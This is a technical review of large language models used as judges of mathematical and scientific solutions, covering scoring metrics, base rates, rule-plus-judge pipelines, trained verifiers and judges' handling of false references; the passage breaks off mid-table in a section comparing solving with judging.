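# Large language models as judges of mathematical and scientific reasoning: accuracy, bias, cost and failure under distribution shift

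## What an LLM judge does and how its verdicts are scored

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to decide whether a solution to a problem is correct. It has not been trained specially for marking. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator, and it can be the same model as the judge. A trained verifier does similar work, but its developers have fine-tuned it, which means they have trained it further on solutions, or single steps of solutions, labelled right or wrong.

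LLM judges are used because people cannot mark answers as fast as models write them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which every step used 2,048 attempts at olympiad proofs, too many for any panel of mathematicians to mark in time.

LLM judges were first widely used to evaluate chatbots. In 2023 researchers wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for people to rate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It was weak at judging maths. On ten maths questions, with the two candidate answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20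 trials, sometimes on problems that it could solve by itself. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty trials of a 2023 model can't show how accurate current judges are, but the distinction between judging with an answer key and judging without one has lasted.

Formally, a judge is a function that takes a problem x and a candidate solution s, sometimes with a reference r (a known correct answer or a full worked solution), and returns a verdict v, usually 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Judging is called reference-based when r is provided and reference-free otherwise. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also has the judge abstain whenever an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The error rate among the remaining verdicts may then be low simply because the judge abstained on the hard cases, so it is hard to interpret without the share of cases judged.

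An LLM judge can return different verdicts on the same solution from one run to the next. Its self-consistency is how often it repeats the same verdict, though elsewhere in the literature the term often means a majority vote over several sampled answers. High self-consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a judge that accepts every solution is perfectly self-consistent.

### The tasks that go by the name of judging

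Take a small invented case. The problem is to find the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and the candidate solution runs as follows:

1. Rewrite the equation as x(x − 5) = −6.
2. So x = 0 or x = 5.
3. The sum is 5.

The answer is right, but the reasoning is wrong because step 2 treats −6 as if it were 0. The solutions are 2 and 3. The sum is still correct only because changing the constant term of a quadratic changes the solutions but not their sum. Whether a judge should accept this depends on its task.

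Matching a final answer to a reference is the narrowest task. The judge receives the key, here "5", and decides whether the candidate's last line means the same. This needs a language model only because answers vary in form ("35", "the answer is 35") and string comparison fails on the variants. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, describes giving the judge the known answer and asking only for correct or incorrect as standard practice. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the judge more sparingly. A program compares maths answers with the reference symbolically, and the judge handles only cases where the reference is a free-form description that no program can match. On the quadratic, an answer-matching judge should return "correct", because its task is only to check the final answer.

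Without the key, the judge has to determine whether 5 is right, and it is unclear whether its verdict should be about the answer or the argument. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give their judges the full solution and no reference answer, but count a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct. A judge that caught the blunder in step 2 and rejected the solution would be scored as making a false rejection.

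Other tasks put the argument itself in question. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, ask for the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step holds. The restriction to the earliest error is sensible, because the status of later steps is murky: step 3 above adds 0 and 5 correctly, but they are the wrong numbers. (The benchmark counts steps from zero, so the right output here would be 1.)

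Proof problems often have no final answer to match, so the judge gives a grade. It has to find any flaw and decide how much of the proof that flaw invalidates. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the olympiads' 0 to 7 scale and run each judge in two settings. Both settings provide the problem and the candidate proof, and one adds a reference proof and a marking scheme with points for each part.

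The last task is choosing the better of two solutions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalises a version in which each pair holds one correct and one incorrect solution from the same generator, and the judge names the correct one. Guessing scores 50%. Pairwise accuracy does not imply accuracy on single solutions, because a judge may reliably rank a good solution above a bad one and still accept both when it judges them separately.

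### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as with the quadratic, and this happens more often on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, doctoral-level annotators for *ProcessBench* found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 32.2% of those to olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench, and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students marked the work of two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the students found the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of cases. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of the 13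 right answers had a sound argument behind it.

Newer models look better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Not all of the fall from half to a sixth is progress, because the two studies covered different subjects and counted errors differently. Guo and colleagues included logical gaps and unjustified conclusions, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims and let plausible but unproved ones pass.

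*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies another standard, which is whether a solution exercises the skill that the problem was meant to test. It reports that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to frontier models came from shortcuts such as numerical search or guessing. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes from their product, a 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. The paper classes this as a hack. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer correct, and a judge instructed to check validity could fairly accept a solution that a judge of method must reject. A judge's accuracy is always measured against one meaning of "correct", which can be a right answer, a sound argument or an approved method.

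### Where people use judges

The most visible use of LLM judges is grading benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions with short known answers. Scale Labs uses OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each model's answer and compare it with the key. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores a 1,000-question version with an "Equality Checker LLM", according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The choice of judge can affect the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

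Judges also supply training rewards and pick among candidate solutions. In the olympiad system of Moshkov and colleagues, one model's verdicts decided which problems were of suitable difficulty for training, and 16 machines were used solely for judging during training. In the competition, the search ended when a candidate proof received 16 unanimous passes, and the finalists then received 48 grades each to decide which one to submit. Some of those verdicts came from fine-tuned checkpoints and some from the general model they started from. GPT-5.5 served as an outside grader to track the system's progress. When time ran out at IMO 2026, the system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models both scored its work at about 32 points of 42. The official graders gave it 30, and the whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of models had over-credited proofs worth a single point,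 so agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct grade if they share blind spots.

Research papers also use prompted judges as a baseline for new methods. *ProcessBench* compared prompted general models with fine-tuned ones, and Guo and colleagues compared their step-by-step checking procedure with ordinary judging by the same models.

### Scoring the verdicts

To score a judge, somebody first has to establish the truth about a set of solutions. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call such a labelled set the golden set, as distinct from the benchmark on which the judge will later work. Two rates describe the judge on it:

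- True positive rate: TPR = correct solutions accepted ÷ all correct solutions
- True negative rate: TNR = incorrect solutions rejected ÷ all incorrect solutions

The false rejection rate, 1 − TPR, is the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects. The false acceptance rate, 1 − TNR, is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR, and a judge that decided by coin toss would average 0.5.

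Someone who wants to use an accepted solution needs a different number, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. That is precision, and it depends on the base rate p, the share of all solutions that are correct:

precision = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)]

Verifier gain, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced, is the improvement over not judging at all:

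verifier gain = precision − p

A hypothetical judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.85. It marks 10,000 solutions from a generator that is right 60% of the time, then 10,000 solutions to problems so hard that only 5% of the solutions are right.

| | 60% correct | 5% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 5,400 of 6,000 | 450 of 500 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 600 of 4,000 | 1,425 of 9,500 |
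| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Verifier gain | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Share of all solutions accepted | 60% | 18.75% |
| F1, "correct" as the positive class | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| F1, "incorrect" as the positive class | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The judge has the same error rates in both columns. On the hard problems, three out of four solutions it accepts are still wrong, because there are so many wrong solutions that 15% of them outnumber 90% of the right ones. Using the share of accepted solutions as the generator's score would give almost 19% instead of the correct 5%. In the easier column, the score is exactly right, but only because 600 false acceptances happen to cancel 600 false rejections.

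The F1 rows are included as a warning that the score depends heavily on which class is called positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of positive cases the judge finds. Zhou and colleagues treat correct solutions as positive, while Guo and colleagues and Yeadon and colleagues treat incorrect ones as positive because they want to catch errors. In the right-hand column, that choice alone changes the F1 for the same verdicts from 0.38 to 0.92. *ProcessBench* also reports an "F1", but defines it as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, which behaves much more like balanced accuracy.

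Collot and colleagues argue that judges should be chosen by balanced accuracy. If two generators truly differ by 10 percentage points, and a judge has the same TPR and TNR for both, the measured difference will be 10 × (TPR + TNR − 1) points, or 7.5 for the judge in the table. The multiplier, TPR + TNR − 1, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences least. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. However, the simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range, and the error rates of real candidates are presumably closer together.

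The argument holds for comparing generators but not for picking out a solution to use, and one of the paper's examples shows why. On 1,000 cases, 8.3% of them safety violations to be detected, Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but Judge B has the higher precision (0.41 against 0.32). If the task were to find correct proofs instead, a mathematician with time to read only the accepted ones would do better with Judge B.

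Errors that cancel can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Ren and colleagues checked their shortcut-detecting judge against experts, who found shortcuts in 35.2% of a sample, while the judge flagged 32.4%. The judge found only 61% of the experts' cases, but the totals nearly agree because about a third of its flags fell on solutions the experts had passed. Ren and colleagues present their shortcut shares as lower bounds because the judge misses so many cases. Since it also wrongly flags many solutions, "rough estimates" would be a safer description.

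A low base rate can be a problem in practice. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open. The agent's built-in verifier, which works in natural language, accepted 212 answers. People could determine whether 200 of these were correct. Of those 200, 63 were technically correct, a precision of 31.5%, but only 13 also answered the question Erdős had meant, a precision of 6.5%. Nobody graded the answers the verifier rejected, so its TPR and TNR on these problems are unknown, and the low precision could reflect either a poor judge or a decent one working on very hard problems. The verifier was still useful as a filter, because it spared a small team from checking answers to most of the 700 problems.

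If a generator keeps producing solutions until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts, the chance that the accepted solution is correct approaches the judge's precision. Verifier gain is the improvement over the generator's own accuracy, p. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The maximum gain is 1 − p, which makes gains hard to compare across generators. With a generator that is right 95% of the time, the judge in the table would have a gain of only 0.04.

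Precision also depends on whether solutions to all problems are pooled or precision is calculated for each problem and then averaged. Suppose a judge accepts nine solutions to one problem, all correct, and one solution to another, which is wrong. Pooled precision is 0.90, but the average over the two problems is 0.50. Lu and colleagues define gain using precision over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues average over problems, and use the generator's unaided success rate for any problem where the judge rejects every solution. Averaging over problems is closer to the situation of a user who resamples until the judge accepts a solution, since that user ends up with one solution per problem.

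### Questions, responses and distribution shift

Any TPR or TNR is measured on particular solutions to particular problems. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a judge is used on and the cases it was trained or tested on. Singh and colleagues, whose experiments concern fine-tuned judges, distinguish shifts in the questions a judge receives from shifts in the responses to them. In a question shift, the problems change in subject, difficulty or form of answer, as when a judge moves from school algebra to organic chemistry. In a response shift, the problems may stay the same, but the solutions come from a different source, such as a newer generator, with a different style and different characteristic mistakes. The two shifts often occur together, since new generators tend to prompt new and harder benchmarks.

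Developers of a trained verifier can measure distribution shift from the labelled solutions they trained it on. A prompted judge learned from an enormous body of text, most of it undisclosed, and nobody outside the company that built it can say how many marked solutions that text included or on what subjects. One therefore cannot say with any confidence that a problem is outside the judge's training distribution. Shift for a prompted judge should instead be measured from the data used to validate it, which can be identified.

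In *KCSAT-ML*, for example, the judge agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of the runs where the program could recover an answer. All of those runs came from the 227 questions with whole-number answers, which simple rules can mark. The judge is most needed for the other 112 of the 339 core questions, and applying the 99.31% figure to them is an extrapolation, even though the two groups differ only in the form of the answer.

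The base-rate arithmetic assumes that TPR and TNR stay fixed when the mix of correct and incorrect solutions changes, which holds provided that the kinds of solutions within each class stay the same. A response shift breaks that condition. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so TNR may fall as p rises. A judge's precision on a new benchmark can therefore drop because correct solutions are rarer or because the judge is worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Distinguishing these causes requires new labels on both accepted and rejected solutions.

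## Checking a final answer against a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, only to find the candidate's final answer and compare it with the reference. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, express this as a formula, which for a problem x, a candidate solution s and a reference r is

verdict = ψ(ε(x, s), r)

The function ε extracts the final answer from the solution, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. If ε extracts the wrong line, ψ compares the wrong text with the reference answer, even if ψ itself makes no errors.

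Ordinary code can do much of this work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, built QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory. One of its reference answers is c = 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², and Claude Opus 4.6 answered c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2. Grading such an answer can take up to four steps:

1. A program extracts the final answer, usually by looking for the box that the prompt told the generator to put around it.
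2. The program normalises both answers, which means removing differences of notation such as stray spaces and alternative ways of typing a fraction. If the two strings are now identical, it accepts. Here they are not.
3. A computer algebra library such as SymPy parses both answers, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. Here the difference is zero, because 3(2λ − 1)² expands to 12λ² − 12λ + 3, so the program can accept.
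4. If the library can't parse an answer or can't reduce the difference to zero, a judge receives the problem, the reference and the candidate, and gives the verdict.

Checkers differ in the details. The one in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) chooses its comparison by type of answer, tries each answer with and without the marks that set off mathematical notation, and accepts if any pair of variants matches. A missing answer counts as a mismatch. (It compares a model's early guesses with that model's own final answer instead of a key, but the mechanics are the same.)

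*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) assigns one checker to each dataset. It uses exact string matching for one set of general-knowledge questions, Math-Verify for maths, and a small Llama model as judge for science and medical questions, among others. Math-Verify is an open-source library of rules for extracting and comparing mathematical answers. The Llama judge doesn't see the candidate's reasoning, because that could bias its verdict.

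### Why rules reject correct answers

Many false rejections by rule-based checkers have simple causes. A long response may contain several intermediate results, and the search pattern picks the wrong one. The generator may leave out a bracket, so the parser fails. Chen and colleagues note that rule-based tools struggle to match "one hundred" with "100". Even when both expressions are well formed, the library may fail to simplify their difference to zero, and no algorithm can do this for every pair of equal expressions. Checkers generally count whatever they can't match as wrong, so these failures become false rejections. A language model judge can correct them because it doesn't need the answer in any particular format.

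Other answers are hard to match because the right verdict depends on the question. The judge's prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives n(n+1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2 as an example of equivalent answers. But if the task was to factorise the second expression, repeating it does not answer the question. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists accepting an equivalent formula when the task was to simplify it as a recurring error of language models as graders.

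Whether a missing unit or a rounded number is acceptable depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) describes a torque problem with the reference answer 6.79 Nm and the candidate answer 6.79. The bare number is acceptable because the question asked for newton metres, but it would be ambiguous if the question had left the unit open. Similarly, 1 + 3.14 is wrong for 1 + π in an exact computation but may be acceptable in an applied problem. No single tolerance suits every question, so the benchmark's writers have to state one.

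In chemistry, a compound's name and its formula may have no characters in common, and an algebra library can't match them. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) therefore gives its judge explicit rules on when names, formulas, units and rounded values count as equivalent. Some formulas fit more than one compound. C₂H₆O is the formula of both ethanol and dimethyl ether, so it is too vague when the answer should be a particular compound. Applying such rules requires some knowledge of chemistry, and each model tested in this study judged its own answers, which Iwase and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

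When a reference lists several values, such as "2, 3", the judge also needs the question to determine whether a correct answer must include all of them or only one. If the problem asks for all solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, "x = 2" is incomplete, but a rule that only searches for the candidate answer inside the reference would wrongly accept it. If the values are alternative acceptable answers, any one of them should pass, and a judge that demands the whole list would wrongly reject a correct answer.

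Sometimes the derivation and the boxed answer disagree. On one QFT-Bench problem, the open model Kimi K3 derived the reference answer, then multiplied it by e to match a more familiar convention and boxed the result. An answer checker should reject this, because the boxed expression is the answer the model gave. On another problem, Claude Sonnet 5 found both field values it was asked for but didn't box them, and Liu, Li and colleagues scored it as incorrect because their prompt had required a box. That rule is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to test instruction following, but it doesn't measure whether a model can do the physics. The opposite mismatch also occurs. Across 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct final answers came with a derivation that didn't support them.

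### Rules first, then a judge

Several recent pipelines run symbolic checks on every answer and call a judge only when those fail. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, tested 15 systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without mathematical software, and collected 3,990 answers. SymPy accepted 39.2% of them. The rest went to three judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which overturned 747 of the rejections (30.8%) by majority vote. Most of the 747 were correct answers in an unexpected form. The judges were unanimous 97.2% of the time, but they were also among the systems under test and may make the same mistakes as one another. People also inspected 30% of the cases sent to the judges.

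In this arrangement the judge sees only answers that SymPy did not accept, so it can only raise a score. The judges contributed about a third of all accepted answers (Snopov and Magai give a range of 23% to 44%), and Snopov and Magai warn that this makes small gaps between models fragile.

Adding an LLM judge to the symbolic checks changes the ranking on QFT-Bench. On symbolic checks alone, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.0%, the same as two older open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 5 then judged the failed answers using the reference answer and a worked solution, which raised GPT-6.1 Sol to 100% and the other two to 85.3% and 86.7%. Another open model, Qwen 3.5 397B, went from five points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 to almost seven behind. Physicists can write the same result under different conventions, and SymPy has trouble reconciling some of them. A ranking based on symbolic checks alone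 would therefore have partly measured how closely each model's notation matched the answer key's.

Running the rules before the judge reduces false rejections but not false acceptances. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rules accept 400 of those and no incorrect ones. The judge then receives the other 200 correct answers and all 400 incorrect ones. With a TPR and TNR of 0.95, it accepts 190 of the correct answers and 20 of the incorrect ones. If it had judged all 1,000, it would have accepted 570 correct answers and the same 20 incorrect ones. The rules therefore reduce false rejections from 30 to 10 and leave false acceptances at 20.

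The calculation also overstates the judge's accuracy, because the answers that rules can't settle tend to be difficult, and a judge is less accurate on them than on a random sample of answers. In *AutoVerifier*, code modules return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and a prompted GPT-5.4 Mini judges the cases on which all of them abstain. Across four benchmarks, the code settled 2,665 cases, or 32% of the total. GPT-5.4 Mini alone would have made 149 errors on those cases, an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 89.6% on the cases left to it.

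*AutoVerifier* also shows the benefit of letting code reject answers. If a question requires yes or no, the reference is "Yes" and the candidate ends with a clear "No", code can reject the answer without a judge. To find such rules, Zhao and colleagues ran the judge on 5,000 labelled examples, grouped its recurring errors, and had GPT-5.5 propose code to handle each group. They kept a piece of code only if it introduced no new errors on the 5,000 examples. This check seems necessary, since a small set of generic shortcuts they tried for comparison settled 502 cases but turned 15 correct verdicts into errors.

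### xVerify

The alternative to combining rules with a general model is to train a verifier specifically for this task. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to 24 benchmarks, covering multiple choice, maths, short answers and classification. They varied whether the prompts included worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning and required a particular answer format. From these responses they drew a training set of 36,941, a test set of 5,194 and a "generalization set" of 5,366. The generalization set covers seven benchmarks that appear in neither of the other sets, and four of the 19 models appear only there.

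GPT-4o labelled every response twice, using two different prompts. People then labelled all the responses in the test and generalization sets, but in the training set only those to harder maths problems and those on which GPT-4o's two labels disagreed. To add variety, the team rewrote maths answers in three to five equivalent forms, changed option letters to numerals, and applied more than 1,000 patterns to the sentences that announce an answer. This expanded the training, test and generalization sets to 43,204, 6,122 and 6,468 responses, respectively. The team fine-tuned 14 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

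| Accuracy (%) | Test set | Unseen benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks, maths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 65.9 | 55.5 | 87.7 |
| OpenCompass (rules) | 79.6 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 97.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 96.9 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| xVerify, 7B | 97.5 | 96.4 | 94.9 |
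| xVerify, 14B | 97.2 | 96.7 | 95.7 |

The overall figures make rules look weaker than they are. Math-Verify was built for maths, and its overall score is low largely because it judged only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The OpenCompass figures leave out short answers and classification, which its rules can't handle. On maths problems from unseen benchmarks, the gap between Math-Verify and GPT-4o is seven points, and CompassJudger, an open model fine-tuned to evaluate responses in general, did worse than Math-Verify.

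Accuracy can mislead even in the maths column, because the accuracies and F1 scores together imply that at most about a fifth of the maths answers in the unseen set were correct. A checker that rejected every answer would therefore score almost 80%. F1, with "correct" as the positive class, separates the methods better. Math-Verify scores 64.2, the smallest xVerify 80.0, GPT-4o 87.9 and the 14B xVerify 90.2. The smallest xVerify is clearly worse than GPT-4o at recognising correct answers to unfamiliar maths problems, although the two looked equal on the test set.

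On unseen data, overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 points for the smallest xVerify model and 0.8 for the largest. The shift was mild, though, because the unseen benchmarks contain the same four kinds of question and the responses to them went through the same rewriting. GPT-4o also supplied the first two rounds of labels, which may have favoured both GPT-4o as a judge and the verifiers trained on those labels.

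### Newer verifiers

Within months, Liu, Liu and colleagues built a harder test, VerifierBench. They gathered more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and discarded those on which three Qwen models gave the same verdict. Of the rest, they set aside for training those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled the remainder, which supplied most of the test set. The 8B xVerify was 80.8% accurate on VerifierBench and GPT-4o 76.4%, and both fell to about 64% on the maths portion. The selection had removed the ordinary answers, so these results don't show how often GPT-4o misgrades those. The team's own trained verifier, CompassVerifier-32B, reached 90.8% overall and 84.1% on maths, helped by training data from the same collection.

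CompassVerifier-32B also led on the hard subset of VerifyBench, a benchmark built by a different group, scoring 89.7% against 83.2% for the 8B xVerify model when each verifier used its preferred prompt. With VerifyBench's own prompt, CompassVerifier-32B dropped to 86.8% and the xVerify models failed to follow the instructions at all, so a trained verifier may work only with the prompt it was trained on.

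Zhao and colleagues provide the most recent comparison, which combines their own runs with figures from earlier papers:

| Accuracy (%) | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| xVerify, 8B | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 |
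| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, prompted | 96.3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 93.1 |

A small general model with a plain prompt now matches or beats the best verifiers of mid-2025. The two systems that outperform it both run code. CoSineVerifier-Tool, a trained verifier, uses code for calculations and unit conversions, and *AutoVerifier* adds code modules to GPT-5.4 Mini. Rewriting GPT-5.4 Mini's prompt raised its average accuracy by only 0.3 points, and adding the code modules raised it by another 1.8.

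There may be little left to gain on these benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between *AutoVerifier* and the benchmark labels, and attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous questions. Given these flaws in the benchmarks, it is rather surprising that none of the code's 2,665 decisions contradicted a label. Perhaps the code settles only cases too clear for anybody to mislabel, but a test on freshly labelled answers would be reassuring.

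### When the judge's knowledge contradicts the reference

Reference-based judging assumes that the judge uses the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by replacing the reference with a false one. They took questions from four factual datasets and wrote two candidate answers to each, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. They showed 13 judges each candidate with each reference. A judge that follows the reference should accept only the candidate that matches the reference it is given, even if that reference is false.

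Many judges did not grade consistently against a false reference. Accuracy fell most on SciQ, a set of school science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type taken from another question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-4o's errors were mostly false rejections. When the candidate answer repeated the false reference, GPT-4o accepted it only 14% of the time, although the two matched. Llama also made false rejections, but it accepted the true answer in 58% of the cases where the reference contradicted it.

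The judges could match answers to references. When the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer to the question, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the false reference was a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This is a concern for grading science, which consists largely of stable facts.

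Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o. On the randomly swapped SciQ references, an instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Showing examples of swapped references made no real difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66.2 points, and a majority vote over several such attempts left it at 65.4. The team read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge's reasoning had used the model's own knowledge to reject the reference as false.

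However, random swaps produce absurd references, such as one that gives the University of California 126 campuses instead of 10, which a human marker would also question. A second version of the experiment used plausible false answers, which are closer to the mistakes in real answer keys. GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points in this version, depending on the dataset, and the loss was smaller when it reasoned before judging.

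GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, did much better and never lost more than 2.8 points, even with random swaps. On SciQ, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 49 points, while the reasoning version lost 14. Larger models weren't reliably better, so the improvement probably comes from training models to reason, though GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

None of the four datasets tests mathematical derivation. A judge is unlikely to have memorised the answer to a new maths problem, but it may work out its own answer and grade by that instead of the reference answer. How often this happens is unknown, but the same design could measure it by altering numbers instead of names.

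### When the reference is wrong

A judge that follows a wrong reference fails correct solutions and passes those that repeat the mistake. If the judge could overrule the reference whenever its own answer differed, it would correct only the errors it detected and would sometimes overrule a reference that was right. This would favour generators that tend to give the same answers as the judge, and nobody would find out that the reference needed fixing.

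It is safer to ask the judge for a verdict against the supplied reference and, separately, a flag if that reference looks wrong. People can then check the flagged problems, correct or remove the faulty ones, and regrade every generator's answers with the same key. In a training run, where there may be no time for this, leaving out flagged problems until someone has checked them is better than rewarding wrong answers.

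VerifierBench labels about 7% of its test cases "Invalid", a category for ambiguous questions and wrong references. The category also includes responses that break off or repeat themselves. Those are faults of the generator, not the benchmark, so a pipeline should record them separately. Judges can't be relied on to find all invalid cases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were markedly worse at recognising them than at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A pipeline can also flag suspect references without a judge, by finding questions where several strong generators agree on an answer that differs from the reference. Somebody should then check those references.

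## Judging a solution without a reference answer

Often there is no reference answer to give the judge. The problem may be unsolved, or a training run may use more problems than anyone has time to write answers for. The argument for trusting the judge's verdict anyway goes like this:

1. Checking a solution is easier than finding one.
2. The judge really does check the solution, instead of solving the problem again and comparing answers, or accepting whatever looks plausible.
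3. Therefore a judge can grade problems that are at the limit of what it can solve, or beyond it.

Judges can be much less accurate without a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither a reference nor background knowledge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 pairs. Adding background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and adding a reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage comes from simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

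### Why checking should be easier

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path through a graph, where each node is a stage of the argument and each edge is a valid inference from one stage to the next. A solver has to find a path from the problem to the answer, while a checker only has to test the edges of a given path. With three possible inferences at each of ten steps, the solver would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths to search, while the checker would have ten edges to test.

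Checking a solution can be easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this asymmetry to the distinction in computer science between P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. The paper distinguishes this from a factual gap, which is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list.

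A written solution is harder to check than a factorization, which can be checked by multiplying the factors. No fixed procedure determines whether one sentence of mathematical prose follows from the last. Solutions also skip steps, and filling a gap can be as hard as solving the problem. A solution that overlooks a case can reach a wrong answer even if every inference on the page looks fine. When a response gives only a factual answer, the judge has no steps to check.

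Checking should therefore help more in some subjects than in others. Across nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to social science, Lu and colleagues found consistently higher verifier gains on a group of mathematical and logical tasks than on the rest.

### The same models as solvers and judges

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, directly compared how well models solve questions with how well they judge answers to them. They took difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions that it had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses, a judge can infer little from their style about which is correct. Of these pairs, 56 are on maths, 98 are on reasoning puzzles, and the rest are on general knowledge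 and coding. Four models then judged the pairs and tried to solve the questions themselves.

| Accuracy (%) | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Reasoning, solving | Reasoning, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
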